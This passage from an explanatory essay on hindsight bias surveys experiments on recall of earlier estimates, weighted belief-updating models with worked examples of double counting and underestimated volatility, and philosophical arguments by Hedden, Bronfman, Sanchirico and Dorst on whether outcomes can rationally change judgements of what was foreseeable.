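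Showing people a number they know is random would test SARA against the other two. The number carries no information about Gandhi, so it should not change what people know or serve as a clue to their old estimate, but it could still trigger the automatic strengthening that SARA proposes. Hardt and Pohl's results with implausible anchors are evidence against a purely automatic process, but those anchors were also far from the original estimates, so the results can't separate the effect of implausibility from the effect of distance.

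Wilson's model does not easily explain how some people recall their original number exactly. It treats everyone's memory as blurred and has no separate step in which retrieval succeeds, whereas the multinomial model starts with that step. The accounts could each be right about different tasks. Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage present RAFT as a model of choices only and say that it does not rule out SARA for numerical estimates.

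### Whether people can return to their earlier view

If learning an outcome changes what people know or what comes to mind, they should find it hard to answer as if they had never heard it. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) challenged this prediction in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*. They gave 90 students scenarios from Slovic and Fischhoff's experiments, each with two possible outcomes, and asked them to estimate the probabilities twice in a row. For one scenario, the students answered first without the outcome and then with it. For another, they answered first with the outcome and then with it removed from the page. The researchers told them to ignore the outcome throughout. Two weeks later, 64 of the students answered again with no outcome on the page.

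| Order | First answer | Second answer | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome absent, then shown | 49.8% | 62.8% | 63.2% |
| Outcome shown, then absent | 58.9% | 49.2% | 54.2% |

The figures are the average probabilities that students gave to the reported outcome. When the outcome was no longer on the page, the bias disappeared, although the students had read the outcome only moments before. Salmen and colleagues argue that people respond to what the experimenter seems to want. A prominently displayed outcome seems relevant, and its removal suggests that a different answer is now appropriate. After two weeks, people stay close to their last answer.

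The result is hard to reconcile with any theory in which outcome knowledge permanently changes how people see a situation. But the students who seemed to return to foresight may only have been trying to look neutral. Uninformed students gave each of the two possible outcomes an average probability of almost exactly 50%, so informed students could match them by answering 50%, without recovering the view they would have held in ignorance. A scenario in which uninformed people favour one side by, say, 80% to 20% would distinguish between recovering that view and giving a neutral answer.

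The outcome still had some influence on students' answers after two weeks. They gave the true outcome a probability of 43.0% in scenarios they had not seen before, and 11.4 points more in scenarios they recognised. When they claimed to remember their earlier answers exactly, the difference was 24.6 points, so being sure of their memory did not mean they were free from bias.

Salmen's experiment also does not directly test RAFT or SARA as accounts of forgotten estimates. The students who saw the outcome first had no earlier estimate to reconstruct, and those who first answered without seeing it had given that answer only moments earlier.

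### Hindsight bias as a by-product of learning

Hoffrage and colleagues concluded that hindsight bias is a by-product of a useful process, updating knowledge after feedback. This doesn't imply that the false memory is useful too. Peter benefits from learning something about Bush, but he gains nothing by misremembering his bet. Whether such a revision can be justified as a judgement about the past is a separate, philosophical question.

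Kreis (2021) set out a testable consequence of the by-product claim in a conference poster. If learning causes the bias, then any information that improves people's knowledge of a subject should produce it, even if they never see the answer they were asked to estimate. For instance, learning the populations of France and Spain might change a person's idea of how large European countries are. If she then tries to reconstruct her forgotten estimate for Italy, her reconstruction should be closer to the truth than the original was. Anchoring on the correct answer can't explain that, because she hasn't seen Italy's population.

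In *Knowledge updating in real-world estimation*, Gross, Kreis and colleagues (2023) tested whether updating knowledge can cause hindsight bias. In one experiment, the standard procedure for producing the bias also improved people's estimates for other items in the same domain, so they had learned something general from the answers. In a second experiment, this kind of general learning produced hindsight bias. This result is the most direct evidence for the causal link, because it rules out the simplest alternative, that people's estimates merely drift towards a number they have just seen.

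Hindsight bias may not always arise this way. The preschool children who gave the correct answer as their own original answer probably remembered the number and forgot where it had come from. Re-estimating their answer from better knowledge would seldom have produced exactly the right number.

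## Models of belief updating that give past events unequal weight

If hindsight bias is a by-product of learning, it may also interfere with later learning, because someone who misremembers what she expected will misjudge how much she should learn from an event. A few researchers have modeled this effect. Many more have studied why people give some evidence too much weight and other evidence too little, usually without mentioning hindsight bias. Their equations make it easier to work out how the bias could affect learning.

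### The weighted updating rule

Under Bayes' rule, a person multiplies the prior odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. In 1980 the economist David Grether published experiments on how people depart from this. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, sets out the rule behind Grether's analysis, which adds two exponents:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × L^β

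L is the likelihood ratio, α is the weight on the prior and β is the weight on the evidence. When both weights are 1, this is Bayes' rule.

Suppose a manager thinks there is a 30% chance that a new supplier is unreliable, so her prior odds are 3 to 7. A delivery then arrives late, which is twice as probable if the supplier is unreliable. By Bayes' rule, her odds become 6 to 7, a probability of 46%. If she gives the delivery a weight of 0.5, she multiplies her prior odds by √2, about 1.4, and her belief rises to 38%. If she gives it a weight of 2, she multiplies them by 4 and her belief rises to 63%, which would be the correct belief after two separate late deliveries.

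The weight on the prior, α, works the same way. If α is 0.5, the manager's odds of 3 to 7 shrink towards even odds, so she starts from about 40% instead of 30%. Psychologists use the term "base-rate neglect" for a prior weight below 1, because people then pay too little attention to how common something was to begin with.

Zinn (2018), in *An Information-Theoretic Foundation for the Weighted Updating Model*, describes a version for a series of events, each with its own weight:

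posterior ∝ prior^α × likelihood₁^β₁ × likelihood₂^β₂ × …

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". After multiplying, one rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. The manager could give one delivery a weight of 0.5 and the next a weight of 2. Zinn also allows the weights to change over time, so that an event can count for less as it gets older.

Researchers had long interpreted a weight above 1 as treating evidence as more informative than it is, but only on intuition. Zinn proved this using information entropy, which measures how surprising a distribution's outcomes are on average. Raising a distribution to a power above 1 and rescaling it lowers its entropy, while a power between 0 and 1 increases it. For example, squaring probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% gives 78%, 20% and 2% after rescaling, while taking their square roots gives 47%, 33% and 19%. The outcomes keep the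 same ranking in both cases.

Giving events unequal weight is not necessarily a mistake. Zinn cites a statistical method by Ibrahim and Chen in which researchers give data from earlier studies a weight between 0 and 1, and current data a weight of 1. A lower weight makes sense if the earlier studies might have measured something slightly different. In models of belief updating, the weights describe how much a person learned from each event, and showing that she should have learned more or less requires a separate argument.

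### Counting the same event twice

Zinn's list of biases that the rule can describe includes base-rate neglect and a tendency to favour the earliest or latest evidence, but not hindsight bias. Benjamin also leaves hindsight bias out of his review and refers readers to a 2012 economic model by Madarász.

Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Inertial Updating*, come closer to connecting hindsight bias with belief updating. They describe people who behave as if they applied Bayes' rule to a distorted version of their prior, and they note that the distortion could represent imperfect memory of an earlier belief. But their distortion is the same whichever event happens, whereas in hindsight bias the memory moves towards the event that did happen. The model by Wilson and colleagues includes this shift, with the recalled estimate lying between the original one and the number the person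 has since seen, but it does not cover what people go on to believe.

The following derivation combines these ideas. It is an illustration, and not a result that Zinn, Dominiak or Wilson published.

Suppose a person's prior odds are O and an event has a likelihood ratio of L, so that her posterior odds should be O × L. Later, her memory of the prior has absorbed a share h of the event's evidence. If h is 0, she remembers the prior correctly. If h is 1, she thinks she always believed what she believes now. Her recalled prior odds are O × L^h. If she then treats the event as news and counts it again, she multiplies by L once more:

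posterior odds = O × L^h × L = O × L^(1 + h)

In the weighted updating rule, this is a weight of 1 + h on the event and a weight of 1 on everything else.

If h is 1 and the manager reviews the supplier's contract some months after the late delivery, she recalls having put the chance that the supplier was unreliable at 46% from the start. She then finds the late delivery in the file, counts it against the supplier again and arrives at 63%, although the evidence supports only 46%.

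The error affects only the event that has distorted her memory. Suppose the file also records an early delivery, which is half as probable from an unreliable supplier as from a reliable one. The two deliveries cancel out, so the manager's estimate should return to 30%. If she counts the late delivery twice and the early one once, she ends at 46%. Unequal weights can therefore make balanced evidence seem to point one way. A general tendency to overreact would not have this effect here, because the deliveries would still cancel out if she counted both twice.

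The derivation depends on the manager rebuilding her belief from the recalled prior. She could do other things, with different results.

| What the manager does at the review | Weight on the late delivery | Belief if h = 1 | Belief if h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps her current belief | 1 | 46% | 46% |
| Starts from the recalled prior and counts the delivery again | 1 + h | 63% | 55% |
| Decides she expected the delivery and learned nothing from it | h | 46% | 38% |

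If she carries her current belief forward, the false memory doesn't distort her view of the supplier. If she concludes that the delivery taught her nothing and goes back to what she thinks she believed before it, she may give it too little weight. So hindsight bias does not by itself imply that people overweight the events they have lived through. Most of the experiments described so far don't show which of the three things people do, because they ended once the participants had recalled or restated their earlier judgements.

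The experiments also differ from the derivation in what people misremember. Participants usually recalled the probability of the event itself, or a number they had guessed, while the manager's false memory concerns a broader claim, that the supplier is unreliable, for which the event is only evidence. Gross, Kreis and colleagues found that general learning about a subject can produce hindsight bias, which makes it plausible that the bias spreads from the event to the broader claim. In RAFT, an outcome fills in facts the person was unsure of, and this could lead to the same error in another way. If the manager infers from the late delivery that the supplier's warehouse is badly run, and later treats the warehouse and the delivery as separate reasons for doubt, she has again counted the delivery twice.

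### Underestimating uncertainty

Hindsight bias has a different effect when people are trying to learn how uncertain something is. An investor expects a share to be worth 100 and it turns out to be worth 110, a surprise of 10 points. To estimate the variance, a standard measure of how widely outcomes spread, she averages her squared surprises, so this one should count as 100. But if she remembers expecting 106, the surprise seems to be only 4 points and counts as 16, which lowers her estimate of the variance.

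Her memory has moved 6 of the 10 points towards the outcome, so h, measured here as a share of that distance, is 0.6. In general, she remembers a surprise as 1 − h times its real size, so its square is (1 − h)² times what it should be. If h is 0.6 every time, her estimate of the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, will settle at 40% of the true value. More experience will make her more confident in this estimate but will not correct it, because each new surprise shrinks in the same proportion.

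Even a milder bias, with h at 0.2, would lead her to underestimate the standard deviation by 20% and the variance by 36%. A textbook rule for investors is to hold a risky asset in inverse proportion to its variance. By that rule, she would hold about 1.6 times as much as she should, or more than six times as much with h at 0.6. She would also underestimate the chance of large losses. If outcomes follow a bell curve and the true standard deviation is 10, a result at least 20 points below expectations has a chance of about 1 in 44. With h at 0.6, she would believe the standard deviation is 4 and put that chance at about 1 in 3.5 million.

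The finance researchers Bruno Biais and Martin Weber (2008), in *Hindsight bias, risk perception and investment performance*, built a theoretical model of people who, once they have seen some information, forget how little they knew before. In the model, these people are never as surprised as they should be, so they underestimate volatility (how widely prices swing) when they learn about it from experience. The model also gave the researchers a basis for measuring the bias in experiments.

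Biais and Weber ran two experiments. *Hindsight Bias, Risk Perception, and Investment Performance*, the 2009 journal version of their study, reports that hindsight bias reduced volatility estimates among 66 students at Mannheim University, as the model predicts. In the other experiment, with 85 investment bankers in London and Frankfurt, bankers with more hindsight bias performed worse. The results held when Biais and Weber accounted for differences in location, information, overconfidence and experience.

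The check on overconfidence is useful because overconfidence might explain both a banker's hindsight bias and his bad trades. The check on experience addresses the possibility that the biased bankers were mostly beginners. It is harder to rule out that poor performance increases the bias, since bankers whose trades have gone badly have more reason to remember having seen the losses coming. O'Reilly's *Illusions*, a book chapter that retells the study, describes hindsight bias as leading to bad trades and poor portfolio performance, but a link between bias and performance among 85 people cannot establish that one causes the other.

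The experiment with students provides evidence that hindsight bias lowers volatility estimates, and the experiment with bankers provides evidence that biased people perform worse. These findings fit together well, but the biased bankers may have performed worse for a reason other than underestimating volatility. For example, traders who don't notice that their view was wrong may keep acting on it.

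The argument also applies only partly to financial markets. Past prices are on record, so an investor can calculate how much a share has moved from day to day without remembering what she expected. Hindsight bias can distort her estimate only if she relies on her memory of her expectations. People probably rely on such memories more often outside finance, for instance when they judge how predictable building costs or exam results are.

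The weighted updating rule fits the manager who counts a late delivery twice, but not the investor who misremembers her surprise, because hindsight bias changes the data she reasons from and so moves her estimate of the volatility. If she had no prior opinion, remembered her surprises correctly and gave them all a weight of 0.5, she would be less sure about the volatility, but her single best estimate would stay the same, because an exponent does not move the peak of a distribution. Zinn draws a similar distinction, suggesting that weighted updating on its own suits people who interpret information correctly and then use it badly, but may not suit people who misinterpret it. In Rabin and Schrag's model of confirmation bias, for example, people misread evidence.

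Hindsight bias may not shrink every surprise by the same proportion. In the model by Wilson and colleagues, an implausible number barely affects recall. With the values used earlier, an outcome 10 points from the original estimate moves the remembered estimate 4.6 points towards it, while an outcome 60 points away moves it by only 0.2. If the model applies to an investor's expectations, which Wilson and colleagues did not test, the squared surprise from the smaller shock would fall from 100 to about 29, while that from the larger shock would stay close to 3,600. The investor would remember that a crash had shocked her but forget how often she had been moderately wrong. Her estimate of volatility would still be too low, but by less than if she had forgotten every surprise equally.

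### Learning how good one's own judgement is

*Hindsight Bias Impedes Learning* (2017) presents a model in which people receive signals (hints or hunches about the world) and try to learn how good their own signals are. "High-type" people are experts with good signals, and the rest are "low-type". People repeatedly act on their signals and see what happens. In the model, people with hindsight bias always come to believe that they are experts, even if they are not.

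A simplified calculation, which is not from the paper, shows how this can happen. Suppose an expert's hunches are right 80% of the time and everyone else's are right 50% of the time. An expert is 80/50 = 1.6 times as likely as anyone else to have a correct hunch, and 20/50 = 0.4 times as likely to have a wrong one. A person who starts with even odds of being an expert and gets five hunches out of ten right should end with odds of being an expert of 1.6⁵ × 0.4⁵, or about 1 to 9. If she remembers two of her five mistakes as correct hunches, she counts seven right and three wrong, and her odds become 1.7 to 1. After 100 hunches remembered in the same proportions, her odds would be more than 200 to 1.

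In this simplified version, the outcome depends on how strong the bias is. If she remembered only one mistake in five as a success, her recalled success rate would be 60%, which is still better evidence that she is not an expert. She would learn the truth, but more slowly. She would come to think herself an expert only if she misremembered more than about a third of her mistakes. The conclusion that biased people "always" think themselves experts therefore requires a bias at least that strong, and experiments would have to show whether people's memories are that bad.

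The would-be expert gives their hunches too much credit because they misremember which ones were right, although they count each hunch only once. This differs from the manager's error, which was to remember the late delivery correctly but blame it too much by counting it twice.

### Other reasons for unequal weight

Hindsight bias is only one possible reason people might give past events unequal weight, and experiments on belief updating mostly point to others. In a typical experiment, participants know that one urn contains mostly red chips and another mostly blue. The experimenter picks an urn at random and draws some chips, and the participants estimate the probability that they came from the mostly red urn. Benjamin quotes an example from the psychologist Ward Edwards in which 70% of the chips in one urn are red and 70% in the other are blue. After eight red chips and four blue ones,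 the probability that the urn is the mostly red one is 97%, but most people say 70% or 80%. In the weighted updating rule, those answers correspond to a weight between 0.25 and 0.41 on the evidence.

Benjamin pooled results from 16 papers on such problems, using only cases in which both urns were equally probable at the start. The weight on the prior makes no difference in these cases, because even odds raised to any power remain even. The average weight on the evidence was 0.20, or 0.38 in experiments that rewarded accuracy. After a single draw, the weight was 0.70, or 0.86 with rewards, so people treat one piece of evidence almost correctly but underweight evidence more as it accumulates.

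An experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, which Benjamin describes, shows how steep the decline can be. Participants saw cards drawn from one of two decks. A particular mark appeared on two thirds of the cards in one deck and one third of the cards in the other. In each version of the problem, two thirds of the cards drawn had the mark.

| Cards drawn, with and without the mark | Correct probability | Median answer | Implied weight on each card |
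|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 80% | 68% | 0.54 |
| 8 and 4 | 94% | 70% | 0.31 |
| 40 and 20 | 99.9999% | 70% | 0.06 |

The answers hardly changed as the number of cards grew, which suggests that people responded to the proportion of marked cards and ignored the total number. Each card in the largest set therefore affected the answers about a ninth as much as each card in the smallest.

These results don't directly test whether people count events twice, though they seem to contradict the idea. The experimenters stated the starting probabilities, so nobody had to remember an earlier belief and hindsight bias had little chance to operate. In everyday life, underreaction and hindsight bias might partly cancel out. If people give an event a weight of 0.7 each time they consider it, and their remembered prior has already shifted by 40% of the resulting change in belief, the total weight is 0.7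 × 1.4 = 0.98, and they could end up with almost the right belief.

Base-rate neglect can also make people give more weight to recent events than to older ones. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating and real-world beliefs*, Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues explain that this happens because each belief becomes the prior for the next. If someone underweights her prior every time she sees new evidence, she discounts the oldest evidence repeatedly. They illustrate the theory with a simulated person who gives her prior a weight of 0.88 at each step. After she has seen eight beads from a box, the first bead has been discounted seven times and has 0.88⁷, or 41%, of the last bead's weight.

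The same person can never become certain. Suppose the boxes contain beads in a ratio of 60 to 40 and, as in the simulation, she gives each new bead a weight of 0.51. Her belief levels off at about 85% however many beads of one colour she sees in a row, because each new bead then adds only as much evidence as she discounts from the earlier ones.

To test for these effects, Ashinoff and colleagues had people watch sequences of eight beads and state their beliefs before the first bead and after each one. They paired every sequence with one that showed the same beads in reverse order. Someone who follows Bayes' rule should reach the same final belief in both cases. In two online studies, the first with 151 participants, people instead gave more weight to recent beads and to beads that contradicted what they already believed, as the theory predicts.

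Ashinoff and colleagues found support for an explanation based on imprecise memory. If people have only a noisy memory of their earlier beliefs, it is rational to rely on it less. Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford (2022) derive a related result in *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts* from a limit on how complex a memory can be. In their model, forecasts vary randomly, and beliefs keep a fluctuating bias that never disappears.

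Base-rate neglect and hindsight bias may both begin with an imprecise memory of an earlier belief. People could give the old belief less weight because they remember it imprecisely, and this would produce base-rate neglect. Or, as in the model by Wilson and colleagues, they could use the outcome to fill in what they don't remember, and this would produce hindsight bias.

### How an experiment could tell them apart

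Researchers can't tell from a single change of mind which bias caused it. The manager who counts the late delivery twice moves from 30% to 63%, and so does a manager who counts it once but gives her prior a weight of only 0.18. If both started from a belief other than 30%, they would reach different answers. The table gives the results for an event with a likelihood ratio of 2.

| Prior | Bayes' rule | Event counted twice | Prior given a weight of 0.18 |
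|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | 63% | 63% |
| 50% | 67% | 80% | 67% |
| 70% | 82% | 90% | 70% |

Counting an event twice and neglecting the prior both exaggerate the change of mind when the event contradicts the prior. When the event confirms the prior, counting it twice makes people too confident, while neglecting the prior makes them not confident enough. An experiment should therefore include people who thought the claim probable before the event. It should also include people who start at 50%, because neglecting a prior of 50% has no effect.

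If the critical event comes first and several others follow it, people who favour recent evidence should give it the least weight, whereas people who have absorbed it into their memory of their prior belief and then count it again should give it the most. An experimenter could test this with mirror-image sequences like those of Ashinoff and colleagues, but would need to leave enough time for people to forget their original beliefs.

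None of this distinguishes double counting from a habit of overreacting to certain events, since both produce a weight above 1. An experimenter has to manipulate memory to tell them apart. Participants could rate the probability of a claim, learn about an event that bears on it, and judge the claim again a week later from a file that includes the event. Half would see their original answer before judging again, and half would have to recall it. The extra weight should disappear among those who see their original answer if hindsight bias causes it, but should be the same in both groups if people simply overreact to the event.

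Seeing the original answer might also correct base-rate neglect, if neglect comes from poor memory. But among people who started at 70%, the reminder should lower the belief of those who count the event twice from 90% to 82%, and raise the belief of those who neglect the prior from 70% to 82%. The experimenter could also check whether the people whose recalled priors moved furthest towards the event gave it the most weight. The derivation predicts a weight of 1 + h for each person, or somewhat less if people underreact to evidence in general. Asking people to recall their prior may prompt them to rebuild their belief from it when they would otherwise have carried their current belief forward, so some participants should judge the claim before anyone asks what they used to think.

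In *Belief Bias Identification*, Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026) shows that researchers can easily mistake one bias for another. Participants in the experiment estimated the percentage of red balls in an urn picked from a set of 99. They reported how probable they thought each range of percentages was, once after an initial set of draws and again after more draws from the same urn. These reports contain more information than a single best guess, so he could separate biases that would otherwise look alike.

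When his model allowed only for errors in weighting the prior and the evidence, the participants as a group seemed to neglect the prior (base-rate neglect) and overreact to the evidence. When he added other biases, the overreaction disappeared and only base-rate neglect remained in the group as a whole. Among individuals, the most common bias was the hot-hand fallacy, which in his model means reading too much into a streak of the same result.

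Gonzalez-Fernandez did not include hindsight bias in his model. If a participant had forgotten her first report, reconstructed it using the later draws and then counted those draws again, the model would probably have classed her as overreacting to the evidence. This probably did not happen often in an experiment where people updated their reports on the same urn, but it could plausibly happen in studies that follow people's beliefs over months.

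## Whether it is rational to revise one's view of what was foreseeable

The manager who put the chance of an unreliable supplier at 30%, but remembers putting it at 46%, is mistaken about what she believed. But she might also ask whether what she knew before the late delivery already gave her good reason to worry. The late delivery could help her answer this, and several philosophers argue that it should. They also argue that much of what psychologists call hindsight bias is reasonable.

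The usual argument against revising one's view of what was foreseeable starts from the fact that evidence can mislead. A forecaster who gives rain a 10% chance may have judged well even if it rains, because rain should follow one in ten such forecasts. The evidential support for a claim is how probable a body of evidence makes it, regardless of what anyone believes, and this doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. If the sky at noon made rain 10% likely, rain at three o'clock doesn't change that. So it seems that anyone who wants to know how strong the earlier evidence was should examine that evidence and ignore what happened next.

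Fischhoff was less strict. He allowed that hearing of a Gurkha victory might justify some change in the relevance ratings, for instance by showing how much the extremes of heat and cold had hurt the British. A reader might also learn something about colonial wars in general and so reason differently from the passage. He still suspected that people mostly impose inevitability on the evidence rather than infer it.

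### Outcomes as clues to earlier evidence

The philosopher Brian Hedden agrees that evidence can mislead and that the truth of a claim does not change its evidential support. In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), he argues that the outcome is still relevant to judging that support, because people are usually unsure how strong the earlier evidence was and the outcome is a clue. He defines hindsight bias as being more confident that someone's evidence strongly supported a claim, or estimating its support as stronger, once one knows that the claim is true. This definition excludes misremembering one's own forecast.

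Sometimes the outcome is a clue to what the evidence was. Hedden gives the example of a juror who must decide how probable a derailment was on a dangerous stretch of railway. The juror has read expert testimony, but a long-serving railway employee has seen things that a briefing can't convey. If a train did derail, the juror should think it somewhat more likely that the employee had seen signs of danger. This inference assumes only that evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, which is hard to deny without doubting nearly everything. Someone who knew that an evil demon was planting misleading evidence should instead think the derailment made it less likely that the employee had seen signs of danger.

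The outcome can also be a clue to which prediction the earlier evidence supported. Hedden imagines someone with raw data on exposure to a chemical and a rare cancer. She runs a regression, a statistical estimate of how one thing varies with another, but can't remember which of two versions of a formula is right. One version gives an exposed person a 0.999 probability of cancer, and the other gives 0.001. She thinks the two are equally likely to be right, so she is 50% confident that a particular exposed person will get the cancer.

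The person does get a cancer diagnosis. This outcome was 999 times as probable if the first version is right, so she should now be 99.9% confident in that version. Her estimate of how strongly the data had supported that diagnosis should rise from 50% to 99.8%. She had all the data from the start but did not know what they supported.

Hedden thinks the same happens in everyday reasoning, where people must weigh an explanation's virtues against each other. When a simple hypothesis fits the facts slightly worse than a complicated one, it is often unclear which the evidence favours. If the simple hypothesis turns out to be true, that is some reason to think simplicity deserved more weight.

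He also argues more generally that learning an outcome should affect one's view of what the evidence supported. Most philosophers accept the converse, that learning what the evidence supports should affect what one believes. If a good statistician tells the researcher that her data strongly support a diagnosis of cancer, she should become more confident in the diagnosis. If one claim raises the probability of another, the second also raises the probability of the first, because P(A | B) > P(A) is equivalent to P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B), which stays the same when A and B are swapped. Learning that the diagnosis is correct should therefore make her more confident that the data strongly supported it.

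This symmetry determines the direction of the revision but not its size. The revision in the regression example is very large because the two possible answers are at opposite extremes. If they had been 0.55 and 0.45, the same reasoning would raise her estimate only from 50% to 50.5%.

One objection is that a perfectly rational person would already know what her evidence supported, so the outcome could teach her nothing about it. Hedden replies that falling short of logical omniscience is a much less embarrassing fault than the one psychologists attribute to people with hindsight bias, and that people who fall short in this way should learn from the outcome. He also doubts that perfect reasoners would be certain of what their evidence supports. Suppose one of them proves a theorem and then hears that her coffee contained a drug that makes 99% of people commit logical errors without noticing.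 It would be unreasonable for her to assume that she is in the immune 1%, even if she is.

Hedden defends revising one's judgement toward the outcome when the outcome is evidence about what was foreseeable. He does not claim that people in experiments revise by the right amount, and he accepts that people may revise too far, or may revise to protect their self-esteem or satisfy a wish for closure.

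### Testing a claim about what was reasonable

Bronfman, in *Rationality in Hindsight*, defends a similar conclusion, but assumes that people know exactly what their earlier evidence was and are uncertain only about what it supported. He imagines a fan predicting whether a fictional basketball star will stay in Cleveland or move to Miami. Cleveland offers more money and a devoted home crowd, while Miami offers a better chance of a championship. The fan decides that the evidence favours Cleveland, though he is not certain that it does. The star then chooses Miami.

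In Bronfman's view, the fan has gained some evidence that he should have expected Miami. Bronfman treats "it is rational to expect Cleveland" as a hypothesis that outcomes can support or undermine, like any other. People defer to a lawyer who has read the same documents but reasons better, and they should defer at least as much to ideal reasoning about their evidence. So the fan should think Cleveland more likely if ideal reasoning favours it than if it does not. If a hypothesis makes an outcome more probable, the outcome is evidence for it, and the outcome's failure to occur is evidence against it.

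Bronfman answers the point about misleading evidence with the example of a coin that is either fair or has heads on both sides. Ten heads in a row are possible with a fair coin, but they are still evidence against its being fair. Someone who began with odds of 10,000 to 1 in favour of a fair coin should end with about 10 to 1. They can still believe that the coin is fair and that something unlikely happened, as long as they admit that their case is now weaker.

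One reply to the objection that outcomes are irrelevant to what was foreseeable uses two imaginary lists of predictions, one from good reasoning about the available evidence and the other from bad reasoning about the same evidence. Nobody knows which is which. If one list kept proving more accurate, people would gradually conclude that it came from the good reasoning. They could not reach that conclusion from many outcomes if no single outcome were evidence for it.

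Another objection is that such criticism is unfair, because the critic knows something that the person making the prediction could not have known. Bronfman compares this critic to a diner who scolds a friend for eating cherry cake without mentioning that he dislikes cherries. The criticism may be correct, but the critic has not faced the same test. It might be fairer for the critic to say that he could have reasoned the same way, and that the outcome has shown them both a better way to reason.

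Bronfman allows for exceptions. Passengers on a sinking ship may all have good reason to think that the only liferaft will reach the shore. If they all climb aboard as a result, they overload the raft and make it less likely to get there. A safe landing might then even be evidence that the passengers had no good reason to expect one.

He does not estimate how strong the evidence from an outcome is, but a simple calculation suggests that it is often weak. Suppose the fan is 80% sure that the evidence favoured Cleveland, and that whichever city it favoured had a 70% chance. If the outcome goes against Cleveland, the fan's odds of 4 to 1 should be multiplied by 30/70. He should then be less confident in his earlier reasoning, but still 63% sure that the evidence had favoured Cleveland.

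### Judging oneself and judging other people

The law professor Chris Sanchirico makes a different distinction in *Finding Error* (2003). He considers it plainly irrational to use an outcome to judge what you yourself would have thought without knowing it. But using the outcome to judge what somebody else thought can be rational if that person was in a position to know more than you, and can't or won't now reveal everything they knew. If that person were omniscient, you could be certain they had expected an accident once you learned that it happened.

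His illustration uses two urns of 100 balls. One contains 75 red balls and 25 black, and the other contains 25 red and 75 black. An experimenter chooses an urn by tossing a coin and shows one ball from it to Group 1 while Group 2 waits outside. Group 1 should be 75% confident that the urn is the mostly red one if the ball is red, and 25% confident if it is black. Group 2 does not know which colour Group 1 saw, so its best estimate of Group 1's confidence is 50%.

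The experimenter puts the ball back and draws a red one in front of everybody. Group 2 should now be 75% confident that the urn is mostly red, and should think there is a 62.5% chance that Group 1's private ball was red. Its best estimate of how confident Group 1 was, before the public draw, that the urn was mostly red therefore rises from 50% to 56.25%. If Group 2 opened the urn and saw that it was mostly red, the estimate would rise to 62.5%. Group 1 remembers its own ball, so it has no reason to revise its account of its earlier belief.

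Sanchirico reaches the general conclusion by linking two correlations. The outcome is a clue to how probable the event really was, and that probability is a clue to what a well-placed person believed. Two such correlations do not always make the outcome a clue to the belief, but they do here because the two draws are connected only through the choice of urn.

Hart and Rinott (2020) prove a broader result of this kind in *Posterior Probabilities*. Before someone receives evidence, she should expect her posterior for a claim to equal her prior on average. But anyone who calculates the chances assuming the claim is true should expect that person's posterior to be higher than her prior on average. They remark that even this simple consequence still seems to be widely unknown.

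### Uncertainty about one's own opinion

In *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst (2024) denies that judging oneself is so different, and extends Hedden's argument to people's estimates of their own earlier opinions. He asks readers to guess how confident his brother is that Dorst likes broccoli. A reader who guesses 60% and then learns that Dorst does like it should raise the guess, because Dorst's brother may well have known.

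Dorst thinks people are also often unsure how confident they are in their own opinions. Someone who says a politician is 75% likely to be too old to campaign effectively may, for all they know, be slightly more or less confident than that. If they also trust their judgement, meaning that they expect to have been more confident of things that are true than of things that are false, learning that the claim is true should raise their estimate of how confident they were.

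He states this as a theorem about covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Let e be the claim and P(e) the person's original degree of confidence in it, treated as a quantity she is unsure of. E stands for her best estimate, the average of the possible values weighted by how likely she thinks each is. By the theorem, her estimate after learning that e is true, E(P(e) | e), is higher than her earlier estimate, E(P(e)), exactly when P(e) has a positive covariance with the truth of e.

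The proof takes a few lines. Write X for the uncertain quantity P(e), T for a number that is 1 if e is true and 0 if it is false, and p for the probability of e that she uses in the calculation. By definition:

Cov(X, T) = E(X × T) − E(X) × E(T)

The average of T is p. The product X × T is zero whenever e is false, so its average is p × E(X | e). Substituting these gives:

Cov(X, T) = p × [E(X | e) − E(X)]

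Dividing by p, which must be above zero, gives the size of the revision:

E(X | e) − E(X) = Cov(X, T) / p

The revision is positive when the covariance is positive, and zero if she knows exactly what her confidence was, because a constant has zero covariance with any variable.

Dorst points out that, by the same theorem, hindsight bias is irrational when people are certain what they thought beforehand, as with the toss of a fair coin, or when they have no reason to trust their earlier judgement. He cites an experiment in which clear objective probabilities reduced or removed the bias, as his account predicts. Like Hedden, he does not claim that people revise by the right amount, and he says they may well trust their earlier opinions too much.

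### How large a revision is justified

The formula becomes simpler for someone whose confidence is calibrated, which means that claims she is 60% confident in are true 60% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The covariance then equals the variance of X, and p equals its average:

justified revision = variance of the earlier confidence / average of the earlier confidence

Suppose someone thinks her confidence that an event would happen was equally likely to have been 0.6 or 0.8. The average is 0.7 and the variance is 0.01, so after learning that the event happened, she should raise her estimate of that confidence by 0.01/0.7, or only about 1.4 percentage points, from 0.70 to 0.714.

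The same formula shows how unsure people would have to be for the shifts in experiments to be justified. The table gives this uncertainty as a standard deviation, and the calculation assumes perfect calibration.

| Case | Starting judgement | Rise in points | Uncertainty needed, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorst's illustration | 60% | 10 | 24 |
| Fischhoff, average ending | 25% | 10.8 | 16 |
| Fischhoff, British victory | 33.8% | 23.4 | 28 |
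| Salmen and colleagues, outcome absent and then shown | 49.8% | 13.0 | 25 |
| Korean footballers whose team won | 70.3% | 1.3 | 10 |

The footballers' small shift requires only modest uncertainty. In Fischhoff's average case, a reader would have to be as unsure as someone who thinks the passage made an ending either 9% or 41% likely, with nothing in between. A student who knows nothing about Nepal in 1814 could well be that unsure. It is harder to believe that the students in the experiment by Salmen and colleagues were unsure by 25 points about an opinion they had given moments earlier. Dorst's example of a rise from 60% to 70% requires far more doubt than he describes when he says that someone might be slightly more or less confident than the number they named.

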